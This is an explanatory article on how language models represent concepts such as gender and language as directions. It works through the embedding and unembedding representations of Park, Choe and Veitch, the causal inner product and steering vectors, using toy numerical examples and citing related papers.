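# Embedding and unembedding representations of the same concept in language models

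## What are the input, hidden and output spaces of a language model?

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one word or word fragment at a time. It works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. In LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The model stores vectors for input words and for output words, and it computes further vectors for the text it is given. To study how a model represents a concept such as male versus female, researchers usually look for a direction among these vectors that leads from "king" to "queen" and also from "actor" to "actress". A concept can have one such direction among the vectors that encode text and a different one among the vectors that score output words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, named the first the concept's embedding representation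 and the second its unembedding representation.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for such arrows to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of a small recurrent network. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) took ten gendered word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in their differences. In that work each word had one vector, so researchers didn't have to choose which vectors to subtract.

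There are three ways to compute "queen" minus "king" in a current language model. One can subtract the vectors the model looks up when the two words appear in its input. One can run the model on two texts, one about a queen and one about a king, and subtract the vectors it computes along the way. Or one can subtract the vectors it uses to score "queen" and "king" as possible next words. Each method gives a list of 4,096 numbers that could plausibly be the male–female direction, but nothing in the model's construction forces the three lists to agree.

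### From a token to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. "King" and "queen" are single tokens, but "princess" splits into "prin" and "cess", so it has no vector of its own.

Take the text "Long live the". For each token the model looks up one row of a table, the input matrix W_E, which has as many rows as there are tokens in the vocabulary. That row becomes the starting hidden state at the token's position. The layers then update it one after another. In the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025),

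hⁱ⁺¹ = hⁱ + Fⁱ(hⁱ),

where hⁱ is the hidden state going into layer i and Fⁱ is the computation that the layer performs. Part of that computation, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. The formula's plus sign matters: a layer adds its output to the hidden state and does not replace it, which is why many papers call the running sum the residual stream.

When a language model reads "Long live the", the hidden state at the position of "the" starts out representing that word and ends up representing a prediction of the next one. In LLaMA-2 7B, the most likely next words are "king", "King", "Queen" and "queen", in that order. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states more generally that the residual stream at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, and that by the last layer the next word can be read from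 it directly.

Two steps remain. A normalization rescales the last hidden state to a standard size, which gives the context vector λ(x), where x stands for the text so far. Then the model compares λ(x) with every row of a second table, the output matrix W_U. The row for a word y is its unembedding vector γ(y), and the comparison is an inner product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results, so that (2, 1)·(1, 1) = 2 + 1 = 3. The result λ(x)·γ(y) is the word's score, or logit. The softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

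P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over every word y′ in the vocabulary.

Since the total is the same for every word, one can write more briefly that P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The total also cancels when one compares two words:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x)] = λ(x)·γ(y₁) − λ(x)·γ(y₂) = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of one word over the other. Suppose a toy model with two coordinates has λ(x) = (2, 1), γ("queen") = (1, 1) and γ("king") = (0.5, 0). The scores are 3 and 1, so the log-odds are 2 and "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king". Subtracting the γ vectors first gives the same log-odds, since (2, 1)·(0.5, 1) = 2.

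This identity means that the relative probabilities of "queen" and "king" depend on the text only through the inner product of λ(x) with one fixed vector, γ("queen") − γ("king"). The differences between unembedding vectors are more meaningful than the vectors themselves because, as Park and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to every row of W_U would leave every probability unchanged.

### What papers mean by "embedding"

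Papers use the word "embedding" for different vectors. In many, it means a row of W_E, the vector a model looks up before any layer has run. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, reserves the word for that starting vector and calls everything after the first layer a latent. Park and colleagues instead use "embedding" for λ(x), the vector at the end of the network. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts their definitions and keeps the name. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes λ(x) as the "output embedding" of the last token, which is accurate but easy to confuse with a row of the output matrix.

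Specialists also mix up these spaces. *Spectral Principal Paths* (2025) restates the definitions of Park and colleagues, but describes the embedding space as where the model maps its inputs "before processing". That description fits W_E but not λ(x), which the model produces only after running all its layers. A reader who took it literally would look for Park and colleagues' concept directions in W_E, which is the wrong matrix.

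Four terms keep the vectors apart.

| Term | Symbol | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | a row of W_E | the vector a model looks up for a token it reads |
| Hidden state, or residual stream | h | the vector at one token position, which every layer reads and adds to |
| Context vector | λ(x) | the last hidden state for the text x, after normalization |
| Unembedding vector | γ(y) | the row of W_U that scores the word y |

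The exceptions are the two names that Park and colleagues gave to concept directions, "embedding representation" and "unembedding representation". An embedding representation is a direction in the space of context vectors and is unrelated to W_E.

### A concept as a direction

Researchers who call a concept a direction claim that one arrow, whatever its length, represents the change from one value of the concept to the other. Reversing the arrow from male to female gives the arrow from female to male. Park and colleagues observed that researchers had been making this claim in three senses without saying how those senses were related.

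The oldest sense is a shared difference between word pairs. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", and other such pairs also line up, their common direction can represent the concept. In practice the pairs line up only roughly. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

Word analogies also hold only roughly in the input embeddings of current models. Guha computed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" from a model's input embeddings and ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the result. Even after he removed every token containing "king", "woman" or "women", "queen" did not come first, though it was among the nearest 40. *ICA Lens* (2026) suggests a reason. It used independent component analysis, a method for splitting vectors into statistically independent parts, on the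 input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small model from Alibaba. "King" and "queen" shared a component for royalty, and "queen" had one for women. But "queen" also had a component for the letter Q, and "king" had one for the letter K, so the difference between their embeddings includes spelling as well as gender.

In the second sense, researchers use a direction to measure a concept. A linear probe computes the inner product of a hidden state and a fixed vector β, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the text is in French. To find β, researchers fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to examples with known answers. How well a probe works depends heavily on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a small model that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes for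 whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, because the hidden states represented the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours".

The third sense is intervention. A steering vector is added to a hidden state to change what the model writes. A common way to compute one is to average the hidden states for many texts with the concept and subtract the average for similar texts without it. For gender, these could be texts beginning "she is the" and "he is the". The effect is easy to calculate at the last step of the network, where adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds between any two words y₁ and y₂ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)). This applies to every pair of words in the vocabulary at once, including pairs that have nothing to do with gender.

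Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call it a type mismatch to find a direction by one of these methods and use it for another, for instance by fitting a probe and then adding β to the hidden state. By analogy, a shopping basket and a price list both have one entry per product, and their inner product is the bill, but adding prices to quantities doesn't give a meaningful basket. A probe is like the price list, because it gives a number when combined with a context vector. Adding the probe to the hidden state usually raises that number, so steering with probes often works to some extent, but it can also change the hidden state in unintended ways.

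All of the reasoning that starts from the softmax formula concerns λ(x) and γ(y), the two vectors combined at the model's final step. Lee and colleagues stress that it proves nothing about earlier layers. This is an awkward limit because steering is mostly done in those layers, and they also report that probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and grew weaker toward the last.

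### Angles, lengths and covariance

The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the vectors point in almost the same direction. A cosine of 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0 means that the vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal. With thousands of coordinates, however, almost any two unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine near zero is therefore expected when two vectors are unrelated, so it is weak evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts separate.

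The multiply-and-add rule is one of many possible inner products. Another might double the product of the first coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal under the ordinary rule, because 1 − 1 = 0, but not under the modified rule, because 2 − 1 = 1. Whether two concept directions are orthogonal therefore depends on which inner product the analyst chooses, often without noticing.

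Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For each item, we multiply the two quantities' deviations from their averages, and the covariance is the average of these products. For example, each word could have a gender coordinate (−1 for male, 1 for female) and a language coordinate (−1 for English, 1 for French). A vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" yields the products 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the covariance is 0, and knowing a word's gender doesn't help predict its language. If the vocabulary held only "queen" and "roi", both products would be −1, and so would the covariance. For vectors with d coordinates, the covariance matrix is the d-by-d table of covariances between all pairs of coordinates.

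### Two comparisons to keep apart

"Input versus output" can refer to two things. One is a comparison of the two stored tables, W_E and W_U. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) explains that W_E has to give the layers a useful starting point, while W_U has to tell candidate words apart at the end. In models that learn the tables separately, a token's two vectors are nearly orthogonal. The average cosine between them was 0.012 in one version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, both open research models. Guha likewise found them largely orthogonal in several other models.

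The two tables are still related. When Lopardo and colleagues rotated one whole table to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them, the average cosine rose to 0.440 and 0.456. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) combines several such measures into an index that is 0 for two unrelated random tables and 1 for identical ones. Six Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35. Words that are neighbors in one table tend somewhat to be neighbors in the other, but the two tables use different coordinates.

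The other comparison is between context vectors and unembedding vectors. The softmax formula in the last step of the network multiplies one by the other, without using W_E. A concept can have a direction in each of these spaces, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* calls the concept "matched" only when the two directions coincide. Some models use a single table for reading and writing, which settles the first comparison by design but not this one. Even in those models, the layers compute λ(x) for each text, while γ(y) stays fixed once training ends, and the direction that measures gender in a context vector may still differ from the one that changes it.

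## Why does one concept have two directions at the output layer?

Measuring gender in a context vector requires knowing only how words for women differ from words for men, but changing gender and nothing else also requires knowing how words differ in language, tense, number and every other respect that should stay the same. The same vector can be used for both only in special cases. Park and colleagues made this precise with two definitions and three results that follow from the softmax formula.

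### Concepts as word pairs

Park and colleagues treat a concept, such as whether the next word refers to a man or a woman, as a hidden variable that is influenced by the preceding text and influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two ordered values. In male⇒female, male is 0 and female is 1. For a concept W, two words that differ only in the value of W form a counterfactual pair, written Y(0) and Y(1). For male⇒female, these pairs include "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen".

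This setup assumes that we can tell the concept's value from the word alone. For example, if the model writes "king", the value is male. A list of word pairs is then enough to specify a concept such as gender, without defining it.

Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary each of them freely, which requires a word for every combination of their values. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't switch from English to French and from English to Russian at once. Separability depends on which combinations are possible, not how common they are, so gender and language would still be separable even if most French text were about men. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of multilingual models that adopts this framework, uses a looser condition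 that is harder to check against a list of words: two concepts are separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other.

### The direction that measures a concept

Definition 2.1 concerns the rows of the output matrix. A vector γ̄_W is the unembedding representation of W if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The number α may vary between pairs, so the differences can vary in length, but they must all point the same way. If such a vector exists, it is unique except for its length.

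A toy vocabulary of four words, with two coordinates each, is enough to show how this works:

- γ("king") = (0, 0)
- γ("queen") = (1, 0)
- γ("roi") = (1, 1)
- γ("reine") = (2, 1)

"Queen" minus "king" is (1, 0), and so is "reine" minus "roi", so the unembedding representation of gender is (1, 0). "Roi" minus "king" is (1, 1), and so is "reine" minus "queen", so the unembedding representation of language is (1, 1).

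The measurement theorem (Theorem 2.2) follows from putting αγ̄_W in place of the difference between unembedding vectors in the formula for the log-odds:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ(x)·γ̄_W.

A single inner product, λ(x)·γ̄_W, thus gives, up to the factor α, the log-odds of "queen" over "king", of "woman" over "man" and of every other such pair. In the toy model, the log-odds for a context vector (a, b) are a for female over male words and a + b for French over English words.

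A linear probe has the same form, but researchers fit it to example texts, so it can pick up anything that correlates with the concept in those texts. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A gender probe fit to such text could predict male from signs of French. γ̄_W comes only from word pairs that differ only in gender, so they suggest that one might view it as an ideal probe.

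### The direction that changes a concept

In the toy model, adding (1, −1) to the context vector makes the output more female without making it more French. It raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by (1, −1)·(1, 0) = 1 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. Adding (1, 0), the direction that measures gender, also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1. But it raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, so the output becomes more French as well.

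The table gives the resulting probabilities for a context vector of (0, 0), which makes all four words equally likely at the start.

| Next word | Before | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 25% | 7% | 13% |
| queen | 25% | 20% | 37% |
| roi | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| reine | 25% | 53% | 37% |

Adding either (1, 0) or (1, −1) raises the total probability of the two female words from 50% to 73%. Adding (1, 0) also raises the total for the two French words to 73%, while adding (1, −1) leaves it at 50%.

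The two directions differ because the language measurement, a + b, also depends on a, the gender measurement. Increasing a by 1 while keeping a + b the same requires decreasing b by 1. The −1 in (1, −1) is this compensation and has nothing to do with how "queen" differs from "king". By the same reasoning, the vector that changes language alone is (0, 1), although the vector that measures language is (1, 1).

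Definition 2.3 states the general idea in terms of texts. Take two texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with context vectors λ₀ and λ₁. They qualify as a pair for male⇒female if the second makes a female word more likely and the two agree about every separable concept Z. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a conference poster, write the two conditions compactly:

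P(W=1 | λ₁) / P(W=1 | λ₀) > 1 and P(Z=1 | W, λ₁) / P(Z=1 | W, λ₀) = 1.

If Z is language, the equation on the right means that a male word is equally likely to be French after either text, and the same holds for a female word. The embedding representation λ̄_W is the vector for which λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W for every qualifying pair of texts.

Lemma 2.4 connects this vector to the unembedding representations:

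λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 for every Z that is causally separable from W.

The proof applies the measurement theorem to the move from λ₀ to λ₁, which raises the odds of female words over their male counterparts. Those log-odds change by α(λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_W, so this inner product must be positive. For a given gender, the move doesn't change the odds of "roi" against "king" or of "reine" against "queen", so (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z must be zero. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W, λ̄_W·γ̄_W must also be positive and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z must be zero. In the toy model, (1, −1) meets both conditions.

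The intervention theorem (Theorem 2.5) follows directly. Replacing λ with λ + cλ̄_W changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αc λ̄_W·γ̄_W, which grows with c. It changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by αc λ̄_W·γ̄_Z, which is zero for every c. The guarantee covers only comparisons within pairs, and, as Park and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on the softmax, log-odds can stay constant while the probabilities change.

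The lemma's converse shows how much information it takes to determine the changing direction. In the toy model, the single equation λ̄_W·(1, 1) = 0 restricts the candidates to a line, and the sign condition restricts them to half of it. In d dimensions, it takes d − 1 such equations, one for each of d − 1 concepts that are separable from W and whose directions form a basis together with γ̄_W. For LLaMA-2 7B, that means 4,095 concepts besides gender. Park and colleagues collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including gender. Even if the other 26 were all separable from gender, their equations would leave a space of at least 4,070 dimensions.

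The embedding representation λ̄_W is also difficult to find directly from texts. The average difference between context vectors for texts like "She is the" and "He is the" equals λ̄_W only if the texts agree on everything separable from gender, and Park and colleagues consider such pairs hard to find in practice. They instead compute λ̄_W from γ̄_W with a causal inner product, which requires a further assumption about the vocabulary.

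### What training leaves open

The two gender directions in the toy model, (1, 0) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0.71. Another model could have exactly the same outputs and a different cosine, so we can't read this number as a fact about how the model understands gender.

Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can reverse, and let b be any fixed vector. Park and colleagues replace the model's vectors as follows:

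γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + b and λ′(x) = A^(−T)λ(x),

where A^(−T) is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new score of a word y is

λ′(x)·γ′(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ′(x)·b.

The extra term λ′(x)·b is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for the old and new vectors.

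If A turns (u, v) into (u − v, v) and b is zero, the toy model's four unembedding vectors become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a context vector (x, y) becomes (x, x + y). The unembedding representation of gender is still (1, 0), but that of language is now (0, 1), so the cosine between them drops from 0.71 to 0. The vector that changes gender alone was (1, −1) and is now (1, 0), the same as the vector that measures gender. With other choices of A, the cosine between the gender and language directions could take any value strictly between −1 and 1.

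So whether a concept's two directions coincide depends on the coordinates that a training run produces. Changing coordinates preserves the inner product of a context vector with a difference of unembedding vectors, and it keeps parallel differences parallel. The two definitions, the lemma and the two theorems rely only on these properties, not on angles between unembedding vectors, so they hold in every coordinate system.

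Researchers noticed this problem before large language models. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) showed that the training objective for word vectors allows them to be transformed by any invertible matrix, but cosines are preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) likewise found that cosines could be arbitrary because training didn't fully determine the learned vectors, even though their inner products were unique.

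The effect can be large. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The average overlap between each vector's ten nearest neighbors before and after was 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical, which corresponds to one or two replacements in ten. A small image network had a similar overlap, though its cosines changed by only 0.05. Equal predictions therefore permit changes of this size, but these networks aren't language models and Cain chose the matrices deliberately, so the results don't measure how much two real training runs would differ.

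*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier result by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues to show that, under a diversity condition, two models with the same d and the same probabilities for every text differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates and a constant shift of the unembedding vectors. The condition is that the context vectors span all d dimensions and that the differences between unembedding vectors do too. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" in one of these models, it is also parallel in the other.

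Without the diversity condition, some parts of the vectors never affect a score. Those parts can differ arbitrarily between models, so parallelism carries over from one model to another only in the parts that do affect scores. Yet Marconato and colleagues note that researchers keep finding parallel differences in simple plots of the full vectors, which equal probabilities alone would not guarantee. They suggest that the chosen dimension happens to satisfy the condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

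A change to training could also remove some of the freedom. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that a measure of similarity is meaningful if the training objective rules out changes that would alter it. For example, forcing all learned vectors to have the same length prevents training from stretching some coordinates and shrinking others. This is a good defense of cosines in models trained that way, but it doesn't cover a language model whose output vectors can have any length.

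### Which representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize the point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that a claim about linear representations is incomplete until it specifies which coordinate changes affect only the description. If all invertible linear maps do, it makes sense to ask whether two difference vectors are parallel, but not whether they are perpendicular. If only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling do, angles and cosines are meaningful too. Lengths are meaningful only if scaling is also excluded.

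This also makes precise the type mismatch between probes and steering vectors. When an invertible matrix multiplies the hidden states, it also multiplies the displacements between them, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of that matrix to keep giving the same readings. Embedding representations are displacements, as steering vectors are, and unembedding representations behave like probes.

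Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule converts probes into displacements consistently in all coordinate systems, except the rule that always returns zero. A consistent conversion requires specifying an inner product. The simplest rule, which copies the probe's numbers into a steering vector, gives inconsistent results in the toy model. In the original coordinates, adding the gender probe (1, 0) makes the output more French as well as more female. In the transformed coordinates, the model has the same outputs before steering and the gender probe is again (1, 0), but adding it changes only gender.

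In their view, any choice of which changes count must include every change that the architecture allows without altering the model's outputs. In LLaMA-2, for example, the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling one factor and halving the matching column of the output matrix keeps every score the same but changes the cosines between unembedding vectors. By this standard, those cosines describe one particular set of weights, not the function that the model computes.

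One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from that geometry must show that it is stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do. The objection has considerable force for steering a single model, because that model's weights determine which vector changes only gender. It is a much weaker defense of using cosines as evidence about how language models in general organize concepts.

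### How well real words fit the definitions

The theorems are short because the definitions assume a lot. A word has an unembedding vector only if it is a single token, which rules out "princess" in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues were left with 63 pairs for singular⇒plural but only 11 for male⇒female, 5 for adjectives with and without "un-", and 4 for pronouns such as "he" and "his". Some single tokens are also pieces of other words. The French words "bas" and "est" are the first pieces of "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors are also used to predict those English words. Park and colleagues had no remedy for this overlap, which they say adds a lot of noise.

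The assumption that a word reveals the concept's value fits grammar and translation better than many concepts that interest safety researchers, such as honesty, because no single word settles whether a statement is honest. Lee and colleagues raise a related difficulty with a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the feature made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge, but there is no natural list of word pairs that differ only in "Golden Gate Bridge". Later work by Park and colleagues relies less on pairs and extends the framework to categories such as mammals within animals, but Lee and colleagues note that it still requires causal separability.

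Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a hidden state contains information and whether the model uses that information to produce its output. Many probing studies test only whether the information is present. The measurement theorem is about the next word, so γ̄_W measures what the model is about to write, which may differ from the text so far. For example, an English sentence ending in "which the French call" is English text, but a good model should predict a French word next. A probe for the language of the text and the unembedding representation of English⇒French should therefore give different results.

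The strongest assumption is that the differences are exactly parallel. Marconato and colleagues prove that two differences are parallel, in the parts that affect scores, if and only if the log-odds of one word pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every possible context. One prompt from the LLaMA-2 experiments is "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", and the model's most likely next word is "king". If "queen" minus "king" were exactly parallel to "woman" minus "man", the model would also have to give "man" a higher probability than "woman" here, with the log-odds in the usual proportion, although the sentence is about playing cards. Exact parallelism would also require "man" and "woman" to be equally likely in any context where "king" and "queen" are. A model seems unlikely to learn either regularity from ordinary text.

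Park and colleagues therefore expect parallelism to hold only approximately. They found no common direction for one of their concepts, which links things to their parts (such as "bus" and "seats"). *When Language Representations Interact* describes the differences as "approximately parallel".

The intervention theorem weakens when the directions are only approximately parallel. Suppose that "reine" in the original toy model sits at (2, 1.2) instead of (2, 1). Adding (1, −1) now raises the log-odds of "reine" over "roi" by 0.8 instead of 1, and lowers the log-odds of "reine" over "queen" by 0.2 instead of leaving them unchanged. This side effect grows with the size of the step. Adding (5, −5) lowers the log-odds of "reine" over "queen" by 1, which cuts the odds to 37% of their original value. A steering vector that seems to change only gender in small steps can therefore also change the language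 in larger ones.

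## How does the causal inner product convert one direction into the other?

In the toy model, a single correction for language turns the direction that measures gender, (1, 0), into the direction that changes it, (1, −1). LLaMA-2 7B would require 4,095 such corrections, and nobody has a list of 4,095 suitable concepts. Park and colleagues instead use a single matrix M, which they compute from the output matrix. Multiplying γ̄_W by M gives λ̄_W.

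### From orthogonal concepts to a steering direction

An inner product takes two vectors u and v and returns the number uᵀMv. Here uᵀ is the row form of u, and M is a symmetric matrix for which uᵀMu is positive unless u is zero. If M is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the ordinary multiply-and-add rule. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal (Definition 3.1) if

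γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

Concepts that can vary independently of each other are therefore orthogonal. The definition uses only unembedding representations, so one can check it without running the model on any text.

In the toy model, gender is (1, 0) and language is (1, 1). Their ordinary inner product is 1, not 0, so it is not causal here. The matrix with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8) gives a causal inner product, because it turns (1, 1) into (0, 4), and (1, 0)·(0, 4) = 0. It also turns (1, 0) into (4, −4). The vectors (4, −4) and (0, 4) point the same way as (1, −1) and (0, 1), which change gender alone and language alone, respectively.

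The unification theorem (Theorem 3.2) explains why. The vector Mγ̄_W meets both of the lemma's conditions for an embedding representation:

(Mγ̄_W)·γ̄_W = γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W > 0 and (Mγ̄_W)·γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0.

The first condition holds for any inner product, and the second is the definition of a causal one. If W also has the d − 1 separable concepts that the lemma's converse requires, only one direction meets both conditions, so Mγ̄_W must point in the same direction as λ̄_W, though its length may differ.

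Park and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the Riesz isomorphism, a standard way of using an inner product to turn a vector into a measurement of other vectors. For a fixed vector u, the measurement is the row uᵀM, which gives the number uᵀMv for any vector v. For gender in the toy model, the row is (4, −4). It gives 4 for the difference "queen" minus "king" and 0 for "roi" minus "king". A context vector also gives a number for each word vector, so adding this row to a context vector avoids the type mismatch of adding γ̄_W itself.

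This conversion still works after the changes of coordinates that training doesn't rule out, because M changes along with the vectors. In the transformed version of the toy model, where gender and language are perpendicular, a multiple of the identity matrix defines a causal inner product, and it correctly leaves the gender direction unchanged.

### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

In principle, one could find M by collecting thousands of concept directions and solving for a matrix that makes every separable pair orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it takes too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They start instead from the observation that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

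Formally, let γ be the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Assumption 3.3 is that λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent for separable concepts W and Z. The proof needs only that these two values are uncorrelated.

The explicit form of M (Theorem 3.4) follows in a few lines. Take d concepts that are all separable from one another and whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction so that γ̄ᵀMγ̄ = 1, and make the directions the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality then says that GᵀMG = I, where I is the identity matrix, and so

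M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

By the unification theorem, the columns of MG are the embedding representations. Since their readings are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, the covariance matrix of the readings, GᵀM Cov(γ) MG, has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Park and colleagues call this matrix D⁻¹. Solving for the covariance of the unembedding vectors gives

Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹. Park and colleagues make this choice, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and the conversion formula is

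λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* computes Cov(γ) by subtracting the average row from every row of the output matrix, multiplying the transpose of this centered matrix by the centered matrix itself, and dividing by the number of tokens. This calculation uses no word pairs, which are needed only to estimate γ̄_W.

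For the four words of the toy model, the average vector is (1, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (−1, −0.5) for "king", (0, −0.5) for "queen", (0, 0.5) for "roi" and (1, 0.5) for "reine". The first coordinate has a variance of (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the second has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25. In matrix form,

Cov(γ) = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]],

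where each inner bracket is a row. The inverse is the causal matrix used above, and we have now obtained it without knowing which words are female or French. The table shows how much each steering vector changes the score of each word.

| Word | γ | Score change from (4, −4), gender | Score change from (0, 4), language |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
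| reine | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The two columns of score changes are exactly uncorrelated, as Assumption 3.3 requires, because the toy vocabulary contains each combination of gender and language once.

The formula also has a meaning that doesn't depend on any assumption about concepts. Adding a vector v to the context vector changes each word's score by v·γ, and the variance of these changes over the vocabulary is vᵀCov(γ)v. Among all the vectors that raise the measurement of W by a given amount, the one whose score changes have the smallest variance is a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. In the toy model, (1, 0) and (1, −1) both raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but the variance is 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.25 for (1, −1). The variance weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so an obscure word fragment counts as much as "the".

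Because the conversion divides by variance, the embedding direction should also lie roughly where variance is lower than it is along the unembedding direction. Suppose that unembedding vectors have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. The inverse covariance turns the direction (10, 1), which lies mostly along the high-variance axis, into (0.1, 1), which lies mostly along the low-variance one. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found a similar contrast in real models. In the four models where they made the comparison, differences between the unembedding vectors of concept pairs lay more in high-variance directions than differences between random tokens did. In all 17 models of their main analysis, differences between final-layer hidden states leaned toward low-variance directions. These results fit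 the formula, but they would also fit any other conversion that shrinks the high-variance directions enough.

### Whitening both spaces

An equivalent way to do the conversion is to change the coordinates of both spaces until a concept's two directions coincide. Choose a matrix A with AᵀA = M, and replace the vectors by

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A^(−T)λ(x),

where γ₀ is the average unembedding vector. This is one of the changes of coordinates that leave every next-word probability the same. After it, the covariance matrix of the word vectors is the identity, so they vary equally in all directions. Statisticians call such a transformation whitening.

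For the toy model, A can be the matrix that turns (u, v) into (2u − 2v, 2v). After centering, the words become the corners of a square:

- g("king") = (−1, −1)
- g("queen") = (1, −1)
- g("roi") = (−1, 1)
- g("reine") = (1, 1)

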